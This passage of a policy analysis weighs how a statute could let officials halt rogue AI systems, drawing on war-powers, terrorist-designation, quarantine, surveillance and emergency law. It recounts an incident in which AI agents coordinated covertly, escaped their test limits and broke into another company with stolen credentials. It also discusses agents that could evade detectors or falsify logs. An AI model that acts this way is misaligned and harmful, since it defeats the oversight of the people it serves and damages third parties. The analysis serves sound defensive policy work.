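| What the government must find | A role in the September 11 attacks, or the harboring of those responsible | An "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace | Terrorist activity, or the capability and intent for it, that threatens Americans or national security |
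| Who decides | The president | The "National Command Authority", usually meaning the president and the defense secretary | The Secretary of State |
| What follows | "All necessary and appropriate force" | "Appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" | Financial institutions block the group's assets, among other consequences |
| How a new member enters | The text has no procedure | Congress amends the law | The secretary makes the findings and tells congressional leaders seven days ahead |

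### How the 2001 class grew

The 2001 authorization was narrower than the draft the White House proposed on September 12. That draft would also have let the president use force to prevent "any future acts of terrorism or aggression" against the country, whoever planned them. Key legislators strongly opposed that language and kept it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007). On September 14, the Senate passed the narrower text 98–0 and the House passed it 420–1. A class defined by a completed attack looks closed, since nobody can join a plot after it has been carried out.

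The authorization's reach still grew. Soon after President Obama took office, his administration told a court that the authorization also allowed it to detain members of "associated forces". Human Rights First's *Authorizing the Use of Force Against ISIS* points out that this phrase does not appear in the 2001 text, and argues that the theory let the administration fight new groups without going back to Congress. The government did limit the term. In a 2015 speech, *The Legal Framework for the United States' Use of Military Force*, the Department of Defense's general counsel explained that an associated force must be an organized, armed group that has entered the fight alongside al-Qaeda and is its partner in hostilities against the United States or its coalition partners.

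By then the military was using the authorization against groups or their members in Yemen, Somalia, Libya and Syria, and against the Islamic State, which had broken with al-Qaeda's leaders. The general counsel argued that the Islamic State had joined Osama bin Laden's war in 2004 and never left it, and that an enemy should not be able to escape the statute by splitting into rival factions. This argument works well against a group that merely changes its name. But the two readings together meant that a group could enter the class by joining al-Qaeda and stay in the class after leaving al-Qaeda.

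The expansion had supporters outside the administration. Senator Robert Menendez told a Senate hearing that Congress and the courts had endorsed it, although the 2011 endorsement by Congress that the general counsel cites concerned detention rather than attack. How the government made these decisions is harder to defend. In mid-2013 a Pentagon spokesperson said that the list of associated forces should remain classified because publishing it would make the groups more credible, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The International Crisis Group (2021), which studies armed conflict, reported that the United States had fought many groups in at least a dozen countries, and that the executive had often changed the scope of the war alone and in secret.

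The 2001 text did little to prevent this. The Congressional Research Service notes that it has no reporting requirement of its own. A separate law on military deployments does require some reports. The House had rejected a motion that would have led to a report every 60 days.

A class that covered "systems that took part in the attack, and any associated with them" would create the same problem for AI. Officials could argue that it included a new model trained on the attacker's output, or another company's agent that had copied one of the attacker's methods. Yet some extension is necessary, because some of OpenAI's agents active on July 19 ran on a different model from the one that led the Hugging Face attack. The statute could require a verifiable link, such as shared weights or use of the same stolen credentials.

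### Naming the threat in section 1642

Section 1642 applies to only four countries, but it covers a much broader range of conduct. Its "attacks" include attempts to influence American elections, so a campaign of false social media accounts could qualify. Adding a fifth country would require an amendment. The Senate's version named only Russia, and the House had no similar provision. Negotiators from the two chambers then added China, North Korea and Iran. This is a better way to expand a class than the secret additions under the 2001 authorization, because the new names were in the text that Congress voted on.

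Under the section, the National Command Authority must first find that a campaign exists, and may then authorize the defense secretary to respond through Cyber Command, the military's cyber operations command. A duty officer cannot act on her own. One authorization could apparently cover a series of operations, so something like a standing authority begins only once that authorization is given. Congress could not make anyone use it. The negotiators complained of the executive's "passivity" toward earlier attacks but could only urge the president to act, and covering a broader class of threat would not have changed that.

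Naming works for states because there are few of them and they last a long time, but a developer can replace a model within months and a thief can rename one in seconds. The official would also have to know whose system it was, which was unknown when Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its systems. Requiring an "ongoing" campaign would be another mistake, because rogue agents could do their damage in a weekend and then stop. The limit to foreign cyberspace is more useful, because a drafter could adapt it to give officials different legal bases for acting directly against machines abroad and at home.

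### Terrorist designation as a list

Designation under 8 U.S.C. 1189 turns a standard into a rule. The Secretary of State first has to judge whether a group threatens national security, which can take weeks. After the group is designated, a bank clerk only has to check whether a name is on the list.

The group can challenge its listing. The secretary must base the findings on an administrative record, and a federal appeals court can review them. In an early case brought by the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran and the Tamil Tigers, Judge Randolph called the statute unique in procedure and substance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) List*, a group can also petition the secretary, who must review each listing at least every five years and revoke it if circumstances have changed enough. The 2001 authorization contains none of these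 protections.

Such a list can grow quickly. President Trump issued an order on designating cartels on January 20, 2025, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio determined on February 6 that eight organizations met the criteria. The designations took effect on February 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Designating Cartels and Other Criminal Organizations as Foreign Terrorists* (2025).

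The State Department designated 18 groups as foreign terrorist organizations (FTOs) in the decade before Trump's second term, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Where FTO-Designated Cartels Operate* (2026) counts 20 Latin American and Caribbean criminal organizations designated since January 2025. So criteria and court review did not keep the class small, though they made its growth visible.

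The size of a list of terrorist organizations also depends on who keeps it. ICCT, a counterterrorism research center in The Hague, counted 81 organizations on the American list, 84 on the British one and 22 on the European Union's. The American list includes only foreign groups, and an American AI list with the same limit would leave out OpenAI and Anthropic.

Without that limit, an official could list a family of models whose copies kept breaking into computers, and cloud companies could check the list automatically before renting out a machine. This would help only from the second incident onward, because a new rogue system would not yet be on the list.

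### The argument for a broad class

Supporters of a broad class could argue as follows:

1. Nobody can predict what form a rogue system will take.
2. Congress amends statutes slowly.
3. A single gap in the law could allow a catastrophe.
4. The trigger should therefore cover any AI system that seriously endangers the public, whatever it does.

Rogue systems are unpredictable, which is a good reason not to name particular models or methods in the trigger. Few people would have guessed that OpenAI's agents would organize themselves through a store for software packages. But those agents also used other people's credentials, which is one of the oldest techniques in hacking. The drafter can define conduct such as using other people's credentials and leave the method open. A list of such acts would still miss a system that does harm in other ways, for instance by persuading people to commit crimes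 for it. A broad class of threat could cover that system, but an official still could not act instantly, because she would need time to find out who had persuaded whom.

Congress is usually slow to legislate. It can act quickly after a disaster, as it did within three days in 2001, but that is a poor time to write a careful definition. Its slowness is a reason to let an official update the class rather than to make the class broad from the start. The cartel designations took a month, and the AI Kill Switch Act provides for yearly updates by rule. Both methods are much faster than most legislation, and companies can read the result.

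The possibility of catastrophe is a stronger argument for a broad class. If a missed threat does 10,000 times as much harm as a wrongful stop, a broad class is worthwhile even if it leads to 9,000 wrongful stops for each extra threat caught. But this holds only if a broad class helps the official catch the threat. It may not help if she hesitates because she cannot tell whether the law applies, or if she is busy with false alarms. A wrongful stop can also be catastrophic, for example when a power grid depends on the system.

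If the emergency power does not cover a threat, the government could still use other powers, such as asking a court for an order, as it did against the Coreflood botnet. A court order is a reasonable response to harms that develop over weeks but a poor one to a system that copies itself to thousands of machines overnight, so even the narrowest class of threats should include unauthorized copying.

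### The argument for a narrow class

One argument for a narrow class is that powers tend to spread to new uses. ASIS International's *US Designates Cartels as Terror Orgs* notes that terrorist designation does not authorize the use of force, but it also cites Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, who wrote that earlier designations had paved the way for military action. By the end of 2025, Trump had partly justified boat strikes and faster deportations by citing the designation of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, according to The Washington Times (2025). A list meant to warn cloud companies about dangerous models could similarly be used to justify seizing servers.

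But narrow wording does not reliably prevent this. The 2001 authorization was the narrow draft. A government without a suitable power may also stretch an unsuitable one. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models in June, it used an export-control directive that, as Perez notes, is unpublished and has no stated legal basis. If a new trigger were so narrow that officials could hardly ever use it, they would probably go back to export controls. A safer law would grant a usable power, limit what officials may do with each finding, and make them publish every addition to the class. An expiry date, discussed in a later section, would also help.

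Legitimate developers also need notice of what the law covers. Perez reports that in June Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". According to the headline of an Axios report he cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable. A company with so little time cannot stop to work out what the law means. An extremely vague class of threat might also be unconstitutional, which a later section discusses.

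A rogue system could read a public list of forbidden acts and learn what to avoid, but an agent that avoided them all would be under control for most purposes. It would steal no credentials, make no unauthorized copies, leave its monitors alone and obey a stop instruction. Human criminals could direct an agent to stay just outside the list, but prosecutors can pursue the criminals themselves.

Instant action needs simple tests, which supporters of a narrow class cite as an argument for it. But a simple test can also be very broad. "Any program running on a federal computer" takes seconds to apply and covers millions of programs, while "an agent that secretly intends to deceive its operator" might take months to apply and cover very few systems. In practice, the need for speed still counts against most broad classes, because they tend to rely on words such as "danger" and "unintended" that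 an official can't check quickly.

### Two classes with different powers

A statute could combine a narrow class for instant action with a broad class for slower measures. The narrow class would cover the four acts and any conduct that met the separate test for damage to data or systems. The broad class would cover any AI system that posed a credible risk of serious harm. For that class, an official could make a company preserve records, answer questions or repair a fault, after giving the company a chance to object.

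The U.S. House of Representatives print of the AI Kill Switch Act lists many of the slower measures as steps that companies might have to be ready to take. These include slowing a model down, cutting its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving a service to a backup or an earlier version. The list also includes suspension and full shutdown, which belong with the emergency powers.

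If the drafters also moved unintended goals and concealed intentions into the broad class, the Secretary could still investigate a customer-service agent that had started giving refunds too freely, but could not switch it off overnight.

The Hugging Face incident shows how the two classes could work together. The message board that OpenAI's staff found on June 27 would have fallen within the broad class, so the official, if told about it, could have required OpenAI to preserve the logs and close the board before running more cyber evaluations. Once agents used stolen credentials against Hugging Face, the narrow class would have let her order an immediate stop, provided that she knew whose agents they were. The narrow class alone would not have covered the message board, and she might have halted a legitimate safety test in June if she had only a broad class to apply.

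Officials would be tempted to use the slower powers in place of the emergency ones. An official who could not prove any of the four acts might order a company to limit its model to one request an hour and call this slowing it down. The statute should therefore treat any measure that prevents most users from working as a shutdown. It should also specify that an order under the broad class is not evidence that a system belongs in the narrow one. This clause would give only partial protection, because a president can combine a finding under one statute with powers claimed under another, as the Tren de Aragua case shows.

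A dangerous system could also cause harm quickly by a method missing from the narrow class. The official could later add that method by published rule, subject to court review, but that would be too late for the first incident. A drafter could cover that case by letting the government pause a system in the broad class for a few hours while it asks a court for a longer order. Even a short pause could do serious damage to a hospital or a payment network, so the government should need good evidence that the danger is immediate.

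## How sure the official must be before acting

A statute that lets an official pause an AI system has to specify how strong her evidence must be. If it requires only "good evidence," which is not a legal standard, she will not know when she may act, and a court will not know afterward whether she was entitled to act. American law already has several standards a drafter could borrow.

| Standard | What the official needs | A familiar use |
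|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that point to wrongdoing, which is more than a hunch | Police briefly stop and question someone |
| Reasonable belief | Specific facts from which a sensible official could draw the same conclusion | Health officials detain a traveler who may carry a dangerous disease |
| Probable cause | A fair probability that her conclusion is right | Police make an arrest |
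| Clear and convincing evidence | Evidence that makes the conclusion highly probable | A court commits someone to a psychiatric hospital |
| "Determines", with nothing added | No stated level of certainty | The Secretary issues an order under the AI Kill Switch Act |

American courts generally avoid assigning percentages to these standards. Probable cause doesn't require a better-than-even chance, while clear and convincing evidence requires well more than that. Reasonable belief is harder to rank because its meaning varies by statute, so a drafter who uses the phrase has to define it.

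The word "determines" settles who decides but not how sure that person must be. A court reviewing an order under the AI Kill Switch Act would probably fall back on general administrative law and ask whether the Secretary's decision was arbitrary. That is a loose test for an order that could shut down a company's main product. Congress was more careful with one kind of emergency surveillance in foreign-intelligence cases, where the U.S. Code defines the Attorney General's determination as "a reasonable determination". That wording gives a court at least some basis to ask whether the facts supported it.

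The statute also has to specify what the official must be sure of. She may be certain that a break-in happened and fairly confident that an AI agent did it, but have no idea whose agent it was. A single standard for the whole trigger would hide that difference, so the drafter should apply the standard separately to the conduct and to the target.

### Reasonable belief in the quarantine rule

Federal quarantine law defines "reasonably believed to be infected" in a way worth copying. Under the U.S. Code's *Regulations to control communicable diseases*, federal rules may provide for apprehending and examining anyone who meets that standard and is about to cross a state line or is likely to infect people who will. The definition, in 42 CFR 70.1 of the eCFR's *Interstate Quarantine*, requires "specific articulable facts" from which a public health officer could reasonably infer that someone has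 been exposed to the disease, directly or indirectly, and "is or may be" carrying it as a result.

Suppose a passenger spends nine hours on a plane beside a man who turns out to have Ebola. She has no symptoms and is probably healthy, but the officer's belief that she may be infected is reasonable because the officer can point to specific facts that support it. A mere impression that a passenger looks unwell would not be enough. The definition therefore requires specific facts, but not a high probability of infection. Its wording closely resembles the Supreme Court's test for a brief police stop in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), although quarantine can last much longer. A drafter who borrows the phrase should know that "belief" sounds more certain than the definition requires.

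Other parts of the rule make up for this leniency. It applies only to diseases that the president has listed by executive order. An infected person who cannot yet pass on the disease is covered only if its spread would be likely to cause a public health emergency. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) must also issue a written order within 72 hours of detaining someone, a limit set in its *Control of Communicable Diseases* (2017). The official who issued the order cannot also review the medical case.

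For AI, the definition could read: *specific facts that the official can state, and from which a sensible official could conclude that the system has committed one of the listed acts.* The listed acts would be the four in the conduct test, such as using a stolen credential. An official could meet this definition with a log entry showing which key the system used and when, but not with a general impression that the system was behaving strangely.

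The idea of exposure is also useful because one agent can pass instructions or stolen keys to another. In the Hugging Face case, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack, so an official who treated every user of the board as exposed would have been right in about 58% of cases. That seems enough to justify pausing and examining them all, but not deleting them.

The quarantine rule requires the same finding whether CDC wants to check on someone by telephone or confine her to a hospital room. An AI statute should instead require more proof for wiping a server than for requesting logs.

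### Emergency tracing during a computer attack

A second model comes from surveillance law. A pen register records the numbers or network addresses that a phone or computer contacts, and a trap and trace device records where incoming traffic comes from. Neither is allowed to capture the contents of a message. Investigators normally need a court order to use either one, but under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of an order for a pen register* (2023), the applicant only has to certify that the information she is likely to obtain is relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation.

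In an emergency, a specially designated officer can install the device before going to court. The U.S. Code's *Emergency pen register and trap and trace device installation*, 18 U.S.C. 3125, allows this if she "reasonably determines" that:

- there is an emergency of a listed kind, such as an immediate danger of death or "an ongoing attack on a protected computer" that amounts to a serious crime;
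- she needs the device before she could get a court order with due diligence; and
- there are grounds on which a court could issue one.

Congress added computer attacks to the list in 2002. Under the U.S. Code, the tracing must stop as soon as the officer gets the information she wanted, a court refuses the order, or 48 hours pass without one. An officer who knowingly installs a device and does not apply for an order within that time breaks the law.

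This is a good design for a mild measure. If the officer is wrong, the government has collected some network addresses that it should not have, and the tracing ends within two days. The same design would be much less safe for direct action, such as wiping a server, because the data would still be gone if a judge later refused the order.

Tracing would have been valuable in July 2026, when nobody could tell where the attack on Hugging Face had come from. But the statute requires the attack to be "ongoing", and Hugging Face contained it soon after discovering it. The statute also requires a crime, and there may not be one if no person intended the break-in. An AI statute could drop the crime requirement and cover attacks that ended within the past week.

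### Comparing the damage of acting with the loss it prevents

Nobody needs evidence to press the stop button beside an escalator, because stopping it usually means only a short walk for riders, while someone whose clothes are caught in the steps could die if it keeps running. Comparing the harm of stopping unnecessarily with the harm of failing to stop can also help a legislature choose a standard of proof for AI.

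Let K be the damage a measure does, L the loss it would prevent if the threat is real, and p the probability that the threat is real. If the official acts, she causes K whether or not the threat is real. If she does nothing, the expected loss is p × L. Acting is better when p × L is greater than K, that is, when p is greater than K/L.

If suspending one company's agents for a day would do $10 million of damage and might prevent a $1 billion loss, the official should act if the threat has more than a 1% chance of being real. If cutting off a large cloud region would do $5 billion of damage and might prevent a $10 billion loss, she needs to be more than 50% sure. The threshold is higher in the second case because the measure does 500 times as much damage, while the possible loss is only ten times larger.

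The rule assumes that the measure will work. If it works only half the time, the official should count only half of L. Even if she were certain the threat was real, the cloud shutdown would then prevent an average of $5 billion in damage at a cost of $5 billion, so it would barely be worthwhile.

The rule also compares acting now with never acting, but the official can often spend an hour checking first. In the first example, suppose the check would settle the matter, and a real threat would do $20 million of extra damage (D) during that hour. Acting at once costs $10 million (K) for certain. Checking first costs nothing if the alarm is false and $30 million if it is real, because she suffers the extra damage and still has to take the measure. Acting at once is better only if p is greater than K/(K + D), which here is one in three. If D were $990 million, the threshold would fall back to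 1%.

A 1% chance can justify a $10 million measure only when there is no time to check. This strongly favors defining the trigger by conduct that an official can verify in minutes.

When L, the feared loss, is enormous, even a tiny probability can justify an expensive measure. An official who valued the survival of humanity at $1 quadrillion could justify a $5 billion measure on one chance in 200,000, a threshold that almost any frightening scenario could meet. The statute should therefore set a minimum standard that applies however large the feared loss is. For any compulsory stop, a sensible minimum is reasonable belief based on specific facts.

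A legislature can estimate K and L in advance and set a standard of proof for each kind of measure, so that officials should not have to work them out during an attack. Reasonable suspicion could be enough to order a company to search its logs. Pausing one system for a few hours could require reasonable belief, and a longer shutdown that affected many customers could require probable cause. Wiping a server or cutting off a whole region should require clear and convincing evidence.

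The standard of proof should rise with the severity of the measure, even though this ignores L and will sometimes be too strict. If the cloud shutdown would prevent a loss of $500 billion, the break-even point is 1% again, and requiring clear and convincing evidence would block an action worth taking. But L is the figure that an official is least able to estimate in an emergency and can most easily exaggerate, while the effects of a measure are more predictable. She can also start with a brief pause and collect stronger evidence while it lasts.

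A low standard of certainty allows an official to act but doesn't ensure that she will. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 in which an escalator trapped a man at a station near Boston. Riders walked past him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. An official who fears blame may hesitate in the same way, even if the law doesn't require her to be very sure.

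### Why extreme measures need more than proof

At the far end of the scale, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) considers three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and quickly against a rogue AI spread around the world. The paper assumes that somebody has already determined the threat to be likely, imminent and catastrophic, so it does not explain how officials would reach that conclusion. However, it is very informative about K and whether the measures would work.

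One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. A windowless building with metal siding can cut the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, so the data centers might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear states might mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate.

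Another option is to shut down the internet. Vermeer thinks the most practical way may be through the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run its root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies of the addresses would keep much of the internet working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Once the internet was down, people would have to hunt for the AI without it, while hospitals and utilities struggled to operate.

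The last option is to release other AI tools against the rogue one. Some would copy themselves widely to use up the computing power the rogue system needs, and others would seek it out and remove it. Vermeer warns that people could lose control of these tools too. The tools would probably also violate the conduct test's ban on copying to other people's computers, so the government would have to exempt its own software from the trigger.

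Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against a system that has spread globally. Suppose, using invented figures, that a measure would do $20 trillion of damage and had a 10% chance of preventing a $100 trillion loss. The probability that the threat was real would have to be 200% for the measure to break even, which is impossible, so no amount of evidence about the threat could justify it. For measures like these, a statute should require officials to show both that the threat is real and that the measure is likely to work.

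His paper also supports trying smaller measures first. Where officials can identify specific targets, he would prefer something like cutting power to a cluster of data centers. That could still do great harm, but it would be easier to justify on the evidence an official might have.

### Why most alarms would be false

Officials may rely on software to find rogue agents, since people cannot watch millions of them. Suppose 10 out of 10 million agents are rogue, and a detector catches 99% of those but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. It will flag about 10 agents that are rogue and about 10,000 that are not, so only about 1 flag in 1,000 will be correct.

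This surprises people because the detector is so accurate. But only one agent in a million is rogue, so even a small error rate across all the others produces a great many false alarms. If the detector ran once a day and an analyst needed ten minutes for each flag, the government would need more than 200 analysts working eight-hour shifts to keep up.

A second, equally accurate detector would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. It would flag only about 10 of the 10,000 innocent agents that the first one flagged, and nearly all the rogue ones, so about half of the agents with two flags would be rogue.

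| Evidence | Rogue agents flagged | Innocent agents flagged | Chance that a flagged agent is rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two detectors with independent errors | 9.8 | 10 | About 50% |
| Two detectors, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 9.8 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

In the last row, the detectors tend to make the same mistakes. They might have learned from the same examples, or might read the same log, which a rogue agent could falsify. A lawful security test could also set off both, because it looks like an attack. The second alarm then adds almost no evidence, though an official who sees two alarms may feel much more confident.

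The second signal should therefore come from different evidence that someone else holds. If a detector at a cloud company flags an agent, the official could ask the apparent victim whether it gave the agent permission to enter. She could also ask the operator to send a stop instruction and see whether it works. These checks can also fail together, for example if one intruder has corrupted both companies' records, but that is less likely than two detectors failing together when they read the same log.

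The K/L rule gives a rough idea of which measures each level of evidence could justify. If each rogue agent would do $1 billion of damage, a single flag with a 0.1% chance of being right would justify a measure costing up to about $1 million. But the official would have some 10,000 flags, and acting on all of them at that price would cost $10 billion. An automatic message asking each operator to confirm that it still controls the agent might cost $100 a flag, or about $1 million in total. Only about 20 agents would have two independent flags, and the government could afford to pause all of them.

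### Whether a detector can hold a reasonable belief

The quarantine rule concerns what a public health officer could reasonably infer, and the tracing statute requires a designated officer to make the determination, so a detector alone cannot meet the test in either statutory model. It can supply the facts, provided that the official can understand them. An alert that an agent used a certain company's key at 3:12 a.m. is a specific fact that she can check. If she receives a score of 0.97 with no reasons, she has to trust the software's conclusion because she cannot draw it herself.

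A legislature might try to solve this by having experts certify the detector in advance. There is some precedent in cases about drug-sniffing dogs, where the officer doesn't have to know what the dog smelled. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that if a genuine organization has tested and certified a dog, a court can presume that the dog's alert gives probable cause for a search, unless other evidence casts doubt on it.

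The comparison with drug dogs is imperfect because police usually use a dog on a car they have already stopped, whereas the AI detector would scan millions of agents that nobody suspects. Certification can establish how often a detector makes mistakes, but not how many rogue agents there are on a given day, and the chance that a flagged agent is actually rogue depends on both. OpenAI's agents were apparently studying a scorer when they attacked Hugging Face, and agents that can do that might also learn to avoid a detector, which drugs can't do.

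The technology may not be ready for such trust either. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, rated the tools that governments might use to stop dangerous AI development. They gave the lowest grade for technological readiness, meaning that not even working prototypes exist, to AI systems that audit AI development and to software that monitors or restricts computing. They add that such software may be easier to subvert than other methods.

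Those ratings are preliminary and more than a year old. They also concern the supervision of AI development, which is probably harder than noticing a break-in. Perez quotes OpenAI as crediting Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with detecting and stopping the July attack. They did this without knowing its source, so software can help detect conduct long before it can identify a target for action.

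Certification would make most sense for mild measures. For example, Congress could let a certified detector automatically pause an agent for ten minutes while the agent's operator confirms that it is under control. No official would need to conclude that the agent had gone rogue, because Congress would have accepted the false alarms in advance. Agents that run medical equipment or industrial machinery would need an exception, since a sudden pause could injure someone. For anything longer than ten minutes, an official should have to review the underlying record and state the facts that convinced her.

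A detector's certificate should be based on tests with real traffic and state how often the detector makes the same mistakes as other detectors in use. The certificate should also lapse when the agents the detector monitors change substantially. A detector tested on last year's agents may have a very different error rate on this year's, and an official could not discover this during an attack.

### What participants in RAND's exercises could not establish

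In 2025, RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times to test how senior officials might cope with this kind of uncertainty (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Across the four runs there were 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. They played the heads of departments who advise the president on national security, while a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

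Each exercise lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories. They did not communicate and had no known motive.

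In the first turn, every group tried to work out who was responsible, because the best responses to China and to a rogue AI were incompatible. Participants saw an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They also wanted a way to tell whether the attack was intentional.

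Participants did not know which machines were vulnerable, whether the government could shut down only those, or how much harm a shutdown would do to the economy and society. Even after they learned that AI agents were responsible, they could not judge the agents' goals. They had no good figure for K, L or p in the K/L rule.

Smith and colleagues report that uncertainty about further attacks pushed participants in the RAND exercises toward more aggressive responses, even disruptive ones. That is a good reason to write the standard of proof before a crisis, rather than while officials are reacting to deaths like the 26 in the exercises. The exercises do not show how hard it is to trace a real attack, because RAND deliberately left the culprit out of the first turn.

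Participants also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was behind the attack. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that an attacker might have compromised. This approach suits a standing authority, because an official can act on proof of the conduct without waiting to identify who is responsible. But isolating a data center is not truly a no-regret measure, because a hospital could lose its records over a false alarm. The official should therefore still need reasonable belief that the particular data center is part of the attack.

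RAND plans to run the scenario again and may give participants better tools for tracing the attack. It has also used the same method in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. A legislature could test a draft trigger in such an exercise by giving officials the text and a set of incomplete logs and seeing whether they agree on which standards the evidence meets.

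### Applying the standards to the Hugging Face attack

The table shows roughly what an official could have concluded at each stage of the Hugging Face attack if both companies had immediately told her what they knew, though no law required them to.

| Date in 2026 | What the companies knew | What the evidence would have supported |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI's test agents were using a package store as a message board | Reasonable suspicion that the agents were slipping their limits |
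| July 5 | The agents had taken control of the store | Probable cause to conclude that they had entered a part of OpenAI's systems that was closed to them |
| July 8–12 | Neither company had noticed that the agents had escaped or begun the attack | Nothing new |
| July 16 | An autonomous agent system had broken into Hugging Face | Clear and convincing evidence of the break-in, but no identified target |
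| July 19 | Agents were misbehaving on OpenAI's own network | Probable cause to stop those test runs, but no known link to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | The companies' evidence matched | Probable cause, and perhaps clear and convincing evidence, that OpenAI's agents were responsible |

A lower standard would have made no difference between July 8 and July 12, because nobody had any facts to apply it to. A duty to report would have mattered more. On July 5, an official who knew what OpenAI knew could have met almost any standard for keeping the tests suspended, and the tests would not have resumed on July 7.

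A low standard would have been most useful on July 16. The official would have had no company to send a shutdown order to, but she could have asked every large developer to search its systems for Hugging Face credentials. The search would have taken each developer's staff perhaps a few hours, so reasonable suspicion that some developer's agents were involved should have been enough to justify the request. OpenAI might then have found the connection before July 20.

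June 27 is the hardest date to judge. Suppose that pausing the test for a week would have cost OpenAI $500,000 and that a break-in like this one does $50 million of damage. The pause would have been worthwhile if more than 1 in 100 such message boards led to a break-in. Nobody knows the actual rate, because developers do not routinely report breaches that lead to nothing worse. If the law required them to report those too, officials could eventually calculate the rate instead of guessing.

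## Declaring the emergency in advance

Even an official with clear evidence may have to wait, because some statutes let her act only after somebody, usually the president, has declared an emergency. A legislature can handle this in three ways:

- A standing emergency is one that the president declares before any particular incident and keeps in force, so that the powers are ready.
- With an incident declaration, the president waits until an attack has begun or is close, and the powers follow from the declaration.
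- With a factual trigger, nobody declares anything. The statute lists the facts, and the official acts when she finds them, as she would under the conduct test.

American presidents have used standing emergencies mainly for economic sanctions, under two statutes from the 1970s.

### The two American emergency statutes

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president declares a national emergency in a published document and must name the statutes whose powers he intends to use. The Act does not define an emergency. According to a presidential message in the Congressional Record (2026), an emergency ends on its anniversary unless, within the 90 days before that date, the president publishes a notice continuing it.

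The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) gives the president emergency powers over property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. To use them, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come wholly or largely from outside the United States. The president may then investigate, regulate, compel or prohibit many kinds of dealing in the property, including its use and transfer.

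These two foreign conditions make IEEPA a poor fit for most rogue AI. If a California company loses control of an agent on its own servers in Virginia, the threat and the property are both domestic. A president could point to foreign customers or shareholders, but his lawyers would have to make that argument during the emergency.

### What the 2015 cyber emergency permits

The United States already has a standing emergency over hostile computer activity, which President Obama declared on April 1, 2015, in Executive Order 13694. It covers "malicious cyber-enabled activities" that originate or are directed wholly or largely from outside the country. The order lets the Treasury Secretary block the property of people responsible for serious attacks, such as those that disrupt critical infrastructure. It also bars those people from entering the country.

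Later presidents have built on it. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, the notice that extended the emergency beyond April 1, 2026, lists the orders that took further steps under it:

- Executive Order 13757 (2016) added interference with elections.
- Executive Order 13984 (2021) told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers.
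- Executive Order 14110 (2023), since revoked, sought reports from cloud companies when foreigners used their machines to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.
- Executive Order 14144 (January 2025) widened the list of conduct, for instance to ransomware.
- Executive Order 14306 (June 2025) limited the sanctions to foreign persons.

The emergency declared in 2015 to freeze hackers' bank accounts had, within six years, become a basis for regulating American cloud companies, including through checks on their customers' identities. This growth was not necessarily bad, since the checks might help against a rogue agent that rents servers under a false name, but nobody reading the original order would have predicted it.

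Blocking property is also very different from stopping a running system. SC Media's *Cyberattacks to remain a national emergency event in the US* says the emergency lets officials seize the assets of people involved in cybercrime, but strictly speaking, blocking only freezes them. The owner keeps the title but cannot use the assets, and American companies need a license to deal with him. If a foreign gang ran an agent on a rented American server, the host would have to stop serving the gang once the Treasury named it, and the agent would lose its machine. This would not work if the agent ran on a hacked computer, where there is no customer account to close, or if the Treasury had not found the agent's owner.

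The Treasury discovered another limit when it used the order against Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments by mixing them. Part of the service was code on a blockchain that nobody, including its authors, could change or switch off, and it kept running throughout the sanctions. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Treasury could not block this code because nobody could own it, so it was not property under IEEPA.

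A rogue AI system would probably not escape in the same way, since somebody usually owns the model's weights and the machine. But those owners may be the victims. If an agent copies itself from a developer in Texas to a hospital in Ohio, blocking property would mean freezing the developer's or the hospital's assets.

The cyber emergency was in force throughout the Hugging Face attack but would have been useless against it, because nobody could name a person to sanction until July 20, and the party then identified as responsible was an American company.

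### What the tariff ruling means for an order against AI

In 2025, President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and invoked IEEPA to impose tariffs in response. On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

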